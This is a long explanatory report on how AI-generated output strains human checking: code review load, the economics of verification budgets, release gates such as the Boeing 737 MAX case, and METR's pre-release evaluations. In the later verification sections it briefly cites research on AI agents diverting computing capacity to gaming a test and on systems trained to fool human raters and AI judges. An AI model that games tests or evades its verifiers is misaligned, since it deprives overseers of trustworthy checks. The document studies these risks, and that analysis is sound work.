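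These are correlations, so AI may not have caused all of the delay. Layoffs or a harder product could also have slowed reviews during the two years in which AI use grew. Pull requests were 51.3% larger at high adoption, and large changes take longer to review whoever writes them. The data come from Faros's platform, and the company recommends that managers invest in the kind of monitoring it sells. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026), a review of 67 sources, treats industry reports as supplementary evidence because their sponsors may bias them.

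Time in review includes waiting as well as reading. In the queue formula, an increase from 8 to 9.6 submissions a day makes the average time in review five times as long, even if reviewers spend the same time on each change. An increase like the one Faros reports could therefore come from a fairly small rise in submissions to teams that were already busy.

Faros disagrees with DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, about which companies are at risk. DORA's *Balancing AI tensions* links higher AI adoption to faster but less stable delivery, and argues that AI magnifies the strengths of well-run organisations. Faros found that well-run organisations had the same problems as others. DORA relies on surveys and Faros on activity records, so the two may be measuring different things.

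Independent surveys also find a heavier load. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at one large software company. Among those who had reviewed code before AI-written changes became common, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said easier. Only 9% of the developers invited to the survey gave usable answers, and those unhappy about review may have been more likely to reply. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, and 77.8% reported an increase in pull requests needing review.

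Some pull requests never get a review. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes an earlier study in which researchers read rejected pull requests from AI agents. The main reasons for rejection included abandonment by reviewers, duplicates, and failing builds or tests.

### Shallower reading

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 47% of respondents said they now more often fell short of the thoroughness they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often. About a third said they fell short in at least half of their reviews. Many also reported larger changes and more pressure to review quickly. One interviewee said that authors "want an approval, they don't want a review".

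More respondents said that descriptions without the necessary context had become rarer (47%) than said they had become more common (20%), perhaps because AI writes descriptions easily. But 49% said authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change, compared with 26% who said less often. Reviewers can no longer rely as much on a well-written description as a sign that the author understood the code.

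AI review tools had not solved the problem. Most respondents who had used AI for review said it made their reviews better and faster, but users were slightly more likely than non-users to have trouble keeping up. Overloaded reviewers probably turn to AI for help, so this doesn't show that the tools add to the load. Among those asked about AI review, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

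Respondents may misremember how carefully they used to read, and the researchers didn't count missed faults. Gergely offers only anecdotes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, but they also suggest that review has become less careful. Some developers reportedly approve a change whenever the AI reviewer has no real comments.

The 2025 Faros figures give an indirect reason to expect that reviewers read each change less closely. Reviewers who were already busy more than half the time can't handle 98% more pull requests at the old pace. Unless the companies added review time, reviewers must have spent less time on each change or skipped some. The pull requests may also have been easier to review, but the published totals don't show whether they were.

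### Merging without review

Faros reports 31.3% more pull requests merged without any review at high AI adoption, but doesn't say how common such merges were to begin with. It also reports a 16.2% increase in the rate of merging. If both figures count pull requests, the unreviewed share of merges rose by only about 13%, for example from 10% to 11.3%.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests from the AIDev dataset, all opened by AI agents in popular public projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI systems, and 16% had a review from at least one person.

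The 61% figure includes pull requests that the projects never merged, so it isn't the share of the agents' work that was merged unread. Duma and colleagues also counted a pull request as unreviewed if it had no review comments, though a maintainer could have read the code and approved it without commenting. The sample also leans heavily toward one agent, OpenAI's Codex, which produced 21,799 of the pull requests, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). If Codex users tend to read the code before they open a pull request, that review leaves no record.

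Duma and colleagues also compared AI-written and human-written pull requests within the same projects.

| Within the same projects | Written by AI agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests in the sample | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| Recorded review by a person | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Human comments that gave instructions to an AI agent | 26% | 2% |

In these projects, people were about as likely to review an agent's work as a colleague's. The high overall figure comes from the remaining projects, where 74% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review. Some of those projects may have only one or two active developers and nobody else to review the code. About a quarter of the comments people left on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a formatting error. These comments show that somebody was involved, but not that anyone evaluated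 the code.

How much human review a study finds depends heavily on how it defines review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) also used AIDev. Among projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks), it classed 9,799 pull requests as reviewed by people. Duma and colleagues found recorded human reviews for only 5,350, even though their sample included projects with as few as 100 stars. The two studies almost certainly count human review differently, so neither study's share of reviewed pull requests is a reliable measure of oversight.

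This evidence does not establish that overload is making people skip more reviews. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 19% said that changes they had wanted to review were now merged without them more often, and 14% said less often, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that reviewers are reading less carefully.

### Limiting submissions

Open-source projects publish their code and usually let anyone propose a change, so their maintainers, who are often volunteers, can't control how much work arrives. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. For six years the project paid people who reported security flaws. AI-generated reports then lowered the share of valid reports from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty, so maintainers had to read three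 to five times as many reports to find each real flaw. The project ended the payments in January 2026.

To see how common such pressure was, Afroz and colleagues used activity from 2023 and 2024 to predict how many pull requests 294 popular projects would have received in 2025 without a surge in AI use. The projects received 6.8% more than predicted, or about 27,000 extra pull requests over the year. Maintainers merged about 41% of the pull requests from people who contributed only once, compared with a predicted 50%.

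But one-time contributors accounted for only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests a week, and regular contributors for almost all the rest. The estimate has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed in 2025. Reported issues, which include bug reports, were 8% below the prediction, though the method was less reliable for issues.

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-quality AI-generated work. It found 1,786 in 76 projects, and two of those projects received 42% of the total. The monthly number rose from a handful or fewer in mid-2025 to 342 in May 2026, then stayed above 320 through July. The true number is higher because many maintainers don't use such labels, but the figures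 don't show that most projects receive many such pull requests.

Maintainers merged fewer than 1% of these submissions and closed half of the rejected ones within about six hours. They gave no explanation for many of the closures. They said they closed 117 pull requests because the work looked AI-generated. About 4% of submitters protested. Quick rejection protects reviewers' time, but judging work by its appearance will sometimes exclude useful contributions.

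Other limits make authors do more before review begins. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 66.5% of practitioners wanted an AI-written change to pass its automated tests before they would review it, and 56.9% wanted a clear description. Many said they would postpone reviewing very large changes that the author had not divided into parts. At the company Newman and colleagues studied, respondents named self-review before submission as a helpful response to overload more often than any other measure, including assigning more people or hours to review.

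These rules shift some of the work of checking back to the author, who can best reduce it. Someone who used AI to produce a change in ten minutes can spend another twenty testing and explaining it, which may save several reviewers from working out what it does.

Stricter limits can hurt a project in the long run. Afroz and colleagues note that open-source projects recruit future maintainers from among their newcomers. A project that accepts changes only from people it already trusts will have a shorter review queue now, but may have fewer reviewers in a few years.

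### Which changes may need no review

Practitioners already distinguish between kinds of change. Rahman and colleagues asked them how likely they would be to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its automated tests. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Kind of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
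| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Reorganising code without changing its behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that handles several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login and security | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The AI questions always came second and asked specifically about further human explanation, so the gaps may exaggerate the effect of AI authorship. Accepting a change without an explanation also differs from merging it unread. Still, the kind of change mattered more than who wrote it. Respondents were far more willing to accept AI-written cleanup than human-written security code.

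A change can reasonably skip human review if an error in it would do little harm and be easy to undo, as is usually true of spelling corrections in a user guide. Skipping review can also make sense when a machine can check everything that matters, as when one tool reformats code and another confirms that the compiled program is identical. Most other changes need human review even if they pass ordinary tests, since maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed.

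Reorganised code may offer the largest savings in review effort. Reviewers were much less willing to accept it from AI, but its main requirement, that the program behave as it did before, is precise. Chip engineers routinely use equivalence checking to prove that a design meets this kind of requirement. Proving it for ordinary software is often harder, but where a tool can, a person only has to judge whether the new arrangement is better.

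A company should classify changes by what they alter, because the author's description may be wrong. A pull request titled "documentation" might also change the script that installs the program. Even real documentation can matter more than it used to, because many developers in the study by Newman and colleagues write down their team's conventions for AI tools to follow, and a mistake in those conventions could affect hundreds of later changes.

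Some companies already sort changes automatically. Gergely reports that Uber estimates the risk of each change and encourages developers to pay extra attention to the risky ones. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani et al., 2026) tested whether a program could predict a pull request's outcome from information available when it was opened. The best models predicted acceptance with F1 scores above 0.95, where 1 is perfect. But high scores are easier to reach when most pull requests are accepted. If maintainers accept 90%, a program that always predicts acceptance scores about 0.95.

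The models were much worse at predicting how long a review would take or how many comments it would attract. They also learned what maintainers tend to accept, which may include faults that maintainers overlook. Pansuriya and colleagues therefore recommend using the models to advise reviewers rather than to make decisions.

Exempting even a modest share of changes from review can greatly shorten a crowded queue. In the earlier example, with 9.5 submissions a day, changes took an average of two days from submission to the end of review. If a fifth of them no longer needed review, 7.6 a day would remain, and the average would fall to about 0.4 days. The saving would be smaller if the exempt changes were the quickest to review. If they took half as long as the average change, the reviewer could handle only about 8.9 of the remaining changes a day, and the average would be about 0.8 days.

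## How much checking is worth buying as AI output gets cheaper

A company that lets low-risk work skip review still has to decide how much to spend on checking the rest. A small invented model illustrates the trade-off. An item, such as a code change or a contract, is wrong with probability p, and an escape costs L dollars. Spending k dollars on checking the item leaves a share e^(−ak) of errors in place, where a is the power of the check. Each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining errors, so it prevents less harm than the dollar before. The expected cost per item, counting both the checking and the escapes, is

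k + pLe^(−ak).

The company should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens at

k* = ln(apL) / a.

This holds if apL is greater than 1. Otherwise even the first dollar spent on checking prevents less than a dollar of loss, so the company should not check. When it does check, the expected loss left per item is 1/a.

Software engineers have long used similar reasoning to decide when to stop testing. *Optimum Testing Time of Software using Size-Biased Concepts* (2019) credits Dalal and Mallows with posing the question in 1988 as a trade-off between the cost of testing and the expected loss from remaining faults. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) describes an approach by Goel and Okumoto that also covers the extremes. It favours no testing when testing or delay is expensive enough, and not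 using the system when faults after release are expensive enough compared with the system's usefulness.

### A worked example

Suppose each $50 of checking removes 90% of the remaining errors, which makes a about 0.046. If 5% of items are wrong and each missed error costs $10,000, the expected loss without checking is $500 an item. Spending about $68 an item on checking minimizes the total cost. That leaves about 0.2% of items wrong and an expected loss of about $22 an item, for a total of about $90.

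If AI cuts the cost of building an item from $500 to $5, the company should still spend $68 on checking it, because the formula for k* doesn't contain the cost of building. The checking ratio rises from 0.14 to about 14, although the company checks each item as carefully as before. The full cost per item, including expected losses, falls from $590 to $95.

Items worth between $95 and $590 are now worth making, so the company will probably make more of them. If it goes from 100 items a month to 10,000, it still spends $50,000 a month on building, but its monthly spending on checking rises from about $6,800 to $681,000. It should also expect about 22 escapes a month, up from one every four or five months.

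If the company keeps its old checking budget instead, it can spend 68 cents checking each item. About 485 of the 10,000 items would still be wrong, at an expected cost of $4.8 million a month. Checking 100 items properly and ignoring the rest would do no better.

The larger budget may also buy less than expected. If demand for reviewers doubles their pay, removing 90% of errors would cost $100 an item. The optimal budget would then rise to $106 an item, and the share of items still wrong after checking would double to 0.4%.

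### What the checking ratio means

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the cost of building at $5.

| Situation | Best spending per item | Items left wrong | Checking ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $68 | 0.2% | 14 |
| Twice as many items wrong before checking | $83 | 0.2% | 17 |
| An escape costs ten times as much | $118 | 0.02% | 24 |
| Checking costs a tenth as much | $12 | 0.02% | 2.4 |
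| Checking costs ten times as much | $181 | 2.2% | 36 |
| Checking costs 25 times as much | $0 | 5% | 0 |

The highest ratio in the table goes with a fairly poor result, because the company is paying a lot for a weak check. A ratio of 2.4 goes with one of the best results and a ratio of zero with the worst, though the company with the zero ratio is still acting sensibly given the only check it can buy. So a manager who sees the ratio rise from 0.14 to 14 can't tell whether oversight has become wasteful, more careful or neither.

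A better check can raise or lower spending. As the price of removing 90% of errors falls from $1,250 to $500, checking becomes worth buying and spending rises from nothing to $181. As the price falls further, spending eventually falls because the company needs less money to remove the same errors. Gordon and Loeb published a close relative of this model in 2002 for spending on computer security, as Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) describe in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*. For the two families of curves Gordon and Loeb considered, the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss expected with no spending. The same limit applies here, so a company facing an expected loss of $500 an item should never spend more than $184 on checking each one.

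In the second row, AI makes twice as many errors, and the best response is to spend $15 more on checking each item, which brings the share of items left wrong back to the same 0.2%. That share depends only on the power of the check and the cost of an escape. To judge whether its checking budget is adequate, a company therefore needs to know how many items it produces, how much harm an error in each could do, and how many errors a given amount of checking removes. It can estimate the last by planting known faults.

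### Errors the check can't find

In the model so far, enough money removes almost any error. Real checks have blind spots. A reviewer who doesn't know a tax rule will miss a breach of it however long the review takes, and AI reviewers often share mistakes with the systems they review. If this check can never find a share u of the errors, the best spending becomes

k* = ln(apL(1 − u)) / a.

With u at 20%, spending falls slightly, from $68 to $63, because the check can find fewer errors. But the share of items left wrong rises from 0.2% to 1.2%, and the expected loss rises from $22 to $122. Doubling the budget for the same check would hardly reduce either.

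Spending on a different kind of check would help much more. If a new check found only the errors the current one misses, and was just as effective against them, the company should spend another $33 on it, which would cut the expected loss by $78. A team whose usual review keeps finding no errors should therefore consider trying a new method before adding hours to the old one.

### Who bears the loss

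The person who decides how carefully to check often bears only part of the cost of a missed error. If an error that costs the company $10,000 costs the employee the equivalent of $2,000 in lost pay and reputation, the employee does best to spend $33 checking each item, while the company would do best with $68. At $33, about 1.1% of items stay wrong, five times as many as at $68.

In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) study this conflict with a more detailed model. Workers can do a task themselves, delegate it to an AI system without checking the result, or delegate it and check. The benefit of delegating is proportional to how much the worker delegates, so the best choice is usually all or nothing, and a tiny difference in a worker's skill at finding errors can reverse that choice. Some workers become less valuable to their employer after getting access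 to AI, even though they are making the best choice for themselves. An employer might therefore see careful checking disappear suddenly, even though workers are as diligent as before.

Random audits could align employees' interests with their employer's. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* that an employee will choose the right amount of checking if the fine for a defect, multiplied by the chance that an audit catches it, equals the damage the defect causes. With damage of $10,000 and a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to be $100,000. The proof assumes that the employer can collect the fine, but few employees could pay that much. The rule is more practical in a contract between companies, where a supplier may have the money or insurance to cover the fine.

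### The economics of unchecked output

Catalini, Hui and Wu apply the same conflict to the whole economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task is

H / (K(A + P)),

where H stands for the task's complexity, K for computing power, A for public knowledge and P for a company's own data. Doubling both computing power and knowledge cuts this cost to a quarter. The cost of verifying the result is

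w(S) × t / S,

where S is the checker's experience, w(S) is the wage that experience commands, and t is the delay before the truth about the result appears. More computing power leaves this cost unchanged.

Hiring more experienced experts may not make checking cheaper. Experience makes a checker faster, but wages may rise more than speed does. If an expert with four times the experience needs a quarter of the time but earns eight times as much per hour, each check costs twice as much.

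The delay matters because Catalini and colleagues count the whole period in which someone is responsible for an undiscovered error. So an outcome that takes a year to appear costs 52 times as much to verify as one that takes a week, even if the reading takes an hour in both cases. Long-term decisions do carry risk for longer, but this measure combines two costs that can be handled separately. Better tools can shorten the hour of reading, and an insurer can carry the year of risk without employing a reviewer for the whole year.

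The verifiable share is the fraction of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people and that people can afford to check. Suppose AI can do 80 of 100 tasks more cheaply than people, and people can afford to check 50 of those 80. The verifiable share is 50%, and the other 30 of the 80 fall into what Catalini and colleagues call the runaway risk zone. If AI improves enough to do 95 tasks more cheaply, but people can't afford to check any of the 15 new ones, the verifiable share stays at 50% while the risk zone grows to 45 tasks.

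They predict that companies will use AI for many of those 45 tasks anyway. In their model, a company chooses a verification budget by weighing its cost against the part of the damage the company has to pay for. Without liability, the budget drops to the minimum. It rises with liability and the amount of AI work, and falls if the AI systems are better aligned.

In the worked example, if a company pays only $400 of the $10,000 that an escape costs, apL falls below 1 and the company's best choice is not to check. Its expected loss is then $20 an item, and everyone else's is $480. Spending $68 an item on checking would have reduced the combined loss from $500 to $22.

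Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of capable checkers to shrink. People learn to recognise errors partly by doing routine work, which AI is taking over. In the simplest version of their model, halving hands-on work without adding practice elsewhere eventually halves experience, which doubles the cost of verification if wages stay the same. Experts who correct AI output also produce training data that helps automate their own jobs. One study they cite found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That fits the prediction, but it is too early to know whether it will lead to fewer senior checkers.

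None of these equations has numbers estimated from data, and the paper's curves are only illustrations. The size of the verifiable share depends on how quickly the two costs change and how much companies will pay for checks. Catalini and colleagues mention failures such as the 2010 "flash crash", when US share prices collapsed within minutes as trading algorithms reacted to a large sale. Such cases show that automated systems can build up hidden risk, but they don't show whether cheap AI output makes companies verify less.

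### Does checking stay tied to human time?

The prediction depends on verification remaining mostly human work, which Catalini and colleagues make partly true by definition. They count any check a machine can do, such as running a unit test, as execution rather than verification. The prediction's practical importance therefore depends on how much checking still requires people.

They do allow companies to use AI for checking, at a cost that falls as computing power grows. But they multiply the resulting loss of alignment by a penalty for shared errors, which they assume to be much larger than 1. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray reports Catalini's view that AI checking AI creates false confidence when both systems share assumptions.

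Whether an AI's review gives a company false confidence depends on how the company uses the review. In Yang and colleagues' test, an AI reviewer found about 72% of bugs for about $3. If it did equally well on the items in the worked example, 1.4% of them would still be wrong after its review. The company would then have three choices.

| Method | Spending per item | Items left wrong | Spending plus expected loss |
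|---|---|---|---|
| People only | $68 | 0.2% | $90 |
| AI only | $3 | 1.4% | $143 |
| AI, then people | $44 | 0.2% | $65 |

AI review saves money here if people still check afterwards, but it isn't worth buying as a replacement for them. The table assumes that people and AI miss errors independently, so it probably overstates the benefit of combining them.

Machine checkers can replace people completely in a few fields. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for a good automatic verifier. Its approvals must track whether a candidate is correct, checking a candidate must cost far less than producing one, and a system trained to fool the verifier must not succeed. By this account, such verifiers exist only for formal proofs, running programs and the rules of games. Human raters and AI judges fail when a system is trained hard enough to please them.

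Generating more answers doesn't make up for a weak check. In one simulation, a program picked the highest-scoring of 4,096 candidates, using scores that had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. It achieved about half the improvement that perfect scores would have given. But a weak check can still be useful if nobody trains a system to pass it. A company that buys an AI model and reviews its output with a different one puts much less pressure on the model to pass the review than a developer that rewards the model for passing.

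Economic theory is an example of partly formal work. In Koren (2026), *Theorist Toolbox*, AI systems assigned to attack each other's arguments caught three of their own false claims. That count doesn't measure how many they missed, and Koren warns that the draft's mathematics is unverified. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes an AI agent that translates economics papers into Lean and can work for a whole day without help, although people still have to check the translated statements.

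So the human part of checking shrinks at different speeds in different fields, and companies may also choose to shrink it. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) describes a possible future in which organisations respond to the bottleneck by having AI systems check one another, while people review only high-consequence or uncertain cases. Such a company would need far fewer reviewers than Catalini and colleagues expect. But it would rely on AI systems to identify the uncertain cases, and if they all made the same error, none would flag it as uncertain.

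### Grading by stakes

Companies can get more from a limited checking budget by spending more where errors do more harm, as avionics makers do with assurance levels. Suppose that of 1,000 items, 900 would each cost $1,000 if wrong and 100 would each cost $91,000. The average is still $10,000, so a company that checks them all equally spends $68 on each, or $68,000 in total.

If it grades them, it should spend $18 on each low-stakes item and $116 on each high-stakes one, for a total of about $28,000. This cuts the checking budget by 59%, while expected losses stay at about $22,000. But about 20 items stay wrong instead of two, nearly all of them low-stakes. A manager who tracked only the number of escapes would think oversight had become much worse.

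Grading works only if somebody can tell which items are dangerous. A $91,000 item that gets an $18 check has an expected loss of nearly $2,000. If the company misjudges 22 of the 100 high-stakes items, it loses everything it saved by grading. The many uses of general-purpose AI make such misjudgements more likely.

### Random samples

Catalini and colleagues regard sampling as inevitable because the supply of experts can't grow as fast as AI output. Sampling is a very efficient way to estimate an error rate, because a random sample of 300 items is about as informative for a million items as for 10,000. But it doesn't catch errors in the items left unsampled. At a rate of 0.5%, a million items would contain 5,000 errors, and the 300 checks would probably find one or two of them.

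Finding no errors in a sample is also weak evidence that a long document has none. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) considers a reviewer who checks b randomly chosen claims out of n. Before the check, the reviewer thinks the document is equally likely to be fully reliable or to contain two false claims. The table shows the result when the reviewer checks five claims and finds nothing wrong.

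| Claims in the document | Chance of missing both false claims | Chance that a document that passes is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% |
| 80 | 88% | 53% |

For the longer document, passing the check raises the reviewer's confidence that it has no false claims only slightly above 50%. To be 80% confident, the reviewer would have to check five claims out of 10 but 40 out of 80. For 90% confidence, the reviewer would have to check seven out of 10 or 53 out of 80. An AI system that adds 70 true claims to a document with two false ones therefore makes it more likely to pass the same check and makes passing less informative.

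The effect is weaker if longer documents contain proportionally more errors. When a fifth of the claims in unreliable documents were false, confidence after five checks fell only from 82% to 76% as documents grew from 10 claims to 80. Bańka and Chudziak also assume that the reviewer judges every sampled claim correctly and chooses claims at random, whereas a good editor would begin with the claims that the conclusion depends on. A company can also make each check more informative, without spending more, by asking for shorter documents.

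### Work that is easier to check

To verify a scientific paper, each reader has to work out which evidence supports which claim and which assumptions the argument depends on, though the author usually knows this already. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" alongside the paper, linking each claim to its evidence, assumptions and definitions. If a blueprint takes the author ten hours and saves each careful reader two, five such readers together save as much time as the author spent.

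Ma has built a prototype, but the hoped-for savings are still unproven. An AI system could also produce a convincing blueprint for a bad paper, and someone would still have to judge whether the evidence supports each claim. The blueprint may help mainly by letting reviewers divide the work, since each can check one link without reading everything.

Ma doubts that better AI alone will solve the problem. The effort of writing a plausible paper used to discourage many unreliable ones. People who want publications more than knowledge can now use any system that produces plausible text, even if the best systems are honest and accurate. In the terms of the worked example, making papers easier to produce can raise both the number of papers and the share that are wrong. A scientific community can keep up only while the time needed to check a paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within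 the time its members have.

Software teams can reduce the work differently, by having people check the rules that changes must follow instead of every change. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) models a team whose AI agents sometimes rely on outdated project knowledge, such as a decision the team has since reversed. If each change relies on five facts and each fact has a 5% chance of being out of date, about 23% of changes rely on at least one outdated fact. Reviewers who read 100 changes a week and catch 80% of these cases would find about 18.

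| Changes a week | Method | Affected changes that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | People read every change | 5 |
| 1,000 | People read 100 changes | 208 |
| 1,000 | The same, with only 1% of facts out of date | 45 |
| 1,000 | An automatic check of every change catches 90% | 23 |

When output grows tenfold, the number of changes that rely on outdated facts and get past review grows about 46-fold, because reviewers read a smaller share of the changes. Keeping project knowledge up to date or checking every change automatically eliminates most of these escapes without adding reviewers. The figures overstate the number of faults, because a change that relies on an outdated fact isn't always wrong.

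The problem seems to be common. Gholinejad examined 452 of the most popular public projects on GitHub and found that 49% had a file of instructions for AI agents. In the typical file that mentioned locations within the project, between 9.5% and 22% of those locations didn't exist, depending on how the references are read. Gholinejad has released a set of tools based on the idea but doesn't report measuring their effect. The tools rely on an AI agent for the review step, so nobody yet knows whether that step catches close to 90% of the affected changes.

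### Paying once for many users

Money spent on checking does the most good when many people use the same item. Suppose 1,000 companies use one AI-written component, and a fault in it would cost each of them $10,000. If each company spends $68 checking it separately, they spend $68,000 in total. If they share a single check, the combined loss of $10 million justifies spending $218 on it, or about 22 cents per company. In the model, this leaves about a 0.0002% chance that the component is faulty, a thousand times lower than after a $68 check.

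Blind spots make sharing riskier than this suggests. If the shared check can't detect a fifth of errors, the component still has a 1% chance of being wrong, and an error would harm every company at once. Part of the money saved should therefore go to a second team that uses different methods.

*EconCSLib* applies the idea to proofs. Economists could build on a shared library without rechecking every result, but they would have to trust that somebody had translated each statement correctly, and people can't confirm every intermediate statement. Preprint sites can also rely on checks that others have done. In October 2025, the computer science section of arXiv began requiring survey articles to pass peer review elsewhere first, after AI had made them quick to write.

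Someone also has to pay for shared checks. Each of the 1,000 companies would prefer to wait for another to pay, so Catalini and colleagues expect companies to invest too little in verification. They want governments to treat verification tools and reliable reference data as public goods, and to make companies liable for more of the harm their AI systems cause.

However, higher spending on checking by everyone doesn't always help. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models companies whose AI agents divert some of their computing capacity from useful work to tasks such as gaming a test. Companies can pay for verification that makes diversion less attractive. If they all do, more capacity goes into useful work, which raises demand for workers and their wages. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which weakens the agents' incentive to do it and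 cancels part of the benefit.

Pinter finds that a small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to verification can still leave people better off, because it reduces diversion without reducing useful production. The paper's numbers come from asking AI models for plausible values, so a government can't use them to decide how large the shift should be.

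## Whether slow checking delays the release of AI systems

A company that has bought a check still has to decide whether to wait for the result. In money terms, another week of checking before release is worth the wait if

pR > D,

where p is the chance that the week reveals a serious fault, R is the extra loss to the company if the fault comes to light only after release, and D is what a week's delay costs. A company that doesn't expect to pay for its faults has a small R and little reason to wait, unless someone else can forbid the release.

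### Three release gates

No law requires a chip maker to delay a release for more checking, but it has a financial reason to do so because it pays for its own mistakes. Suppose new photomasks cost $40 million, a respin holds up sales for 12 weeks and each week of delay costs $5 million. A fault found after tape-out then costs $100 million, so the company should keep checking as long as each extra week has more than a 5% chance of revealing one.

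An aircraft maker can't deliver a new model to airlines until a regulator certifies it, even if the company calculates that it would be better off going ahead. Delay costs the company money, so it has a reason to hurry the people who do the checking.

An AI developer can usually release a model and correct it later over the internet. If a correction costs $1 million and a week's delay costs $5 million, the developer wouldn't spend another week checking even if it were certain to find a fault. If the fault would also cost other people $200 million, a developer that had to pay all of that should wait if the chance of finding the fault were above about 2.5%. A developer that had to pay only a tenth of it would wait only if the chance were above about 24%.

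Releasing early and patching can be sensible when faults show up quickly and do no lasting harm, because millions of users try far more situations than any test team. It works badly when harm is slow to appear or irreversible. Anthropic's engineers took more than a week to trace the bug that made Claude Code forgetful, and users put up with the faulty tool in the meantime. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run a copy, can't recall the copies.

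### How the gate failed on the Boeing 737 MAX

A compulsory check can also fail. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, but two of the aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a wrong reading from a single sensor activated MCAS, flight control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

MCAS worked as specified, so this was mainly a failure of validation. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted activation. On that assumption, Boeing rated the effect in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. Its simulator tests triggered MCAS without simulating the sensor failure, so the test pilots had an easier task than the crews who died, who also faced several other warnings set off by that failure.

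US law lets the FAA appoint a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. According to the House transportation committee's final report (2020), a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, and the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. Boeing later let MCAS move the tail surface about four times as far as first planned. The transportation department's inspector general found that FAA flight testers knew about the change but key certification engineers did not.

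Boeing was also in a hurry, because Airbus was already selling a rival aircraft. It wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed the training. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who acted for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States and cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. R was therefore enormous, but Boeing still didn't wait, probably because the managers who set the schedule thought p was close to zero. The evidence that could have corrected them was scattered among people who had reasons to play it down.

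Congress tightened the rules in 2020 but still let the FAA delegate checking to the companies it regulates. The FAA's acting head had told senators in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. A regulator without enough checkers will tend to rely on the regulated company's employees, and AI regulators are likely to be tempted to do the same.

### What outside testers can do before an AI release

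METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before the model's release in September 2026, under an unpaid agreement (METR, 2026). It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on background trends and on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, which METR then approved.

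Ten days is enough to run existing tests but probably not to build new ones, and the existing tests have become too easy. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, but had too few hard tasks to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because Anthropic had shared a little more evidence. The same month, according to the forum post *The perilous state of frontier AI*, METR tried and failed to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software by itself.

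METR rates a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* says the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. When models began to complete most of them, the estimates became very imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year.

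By November, METR had harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months, and warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

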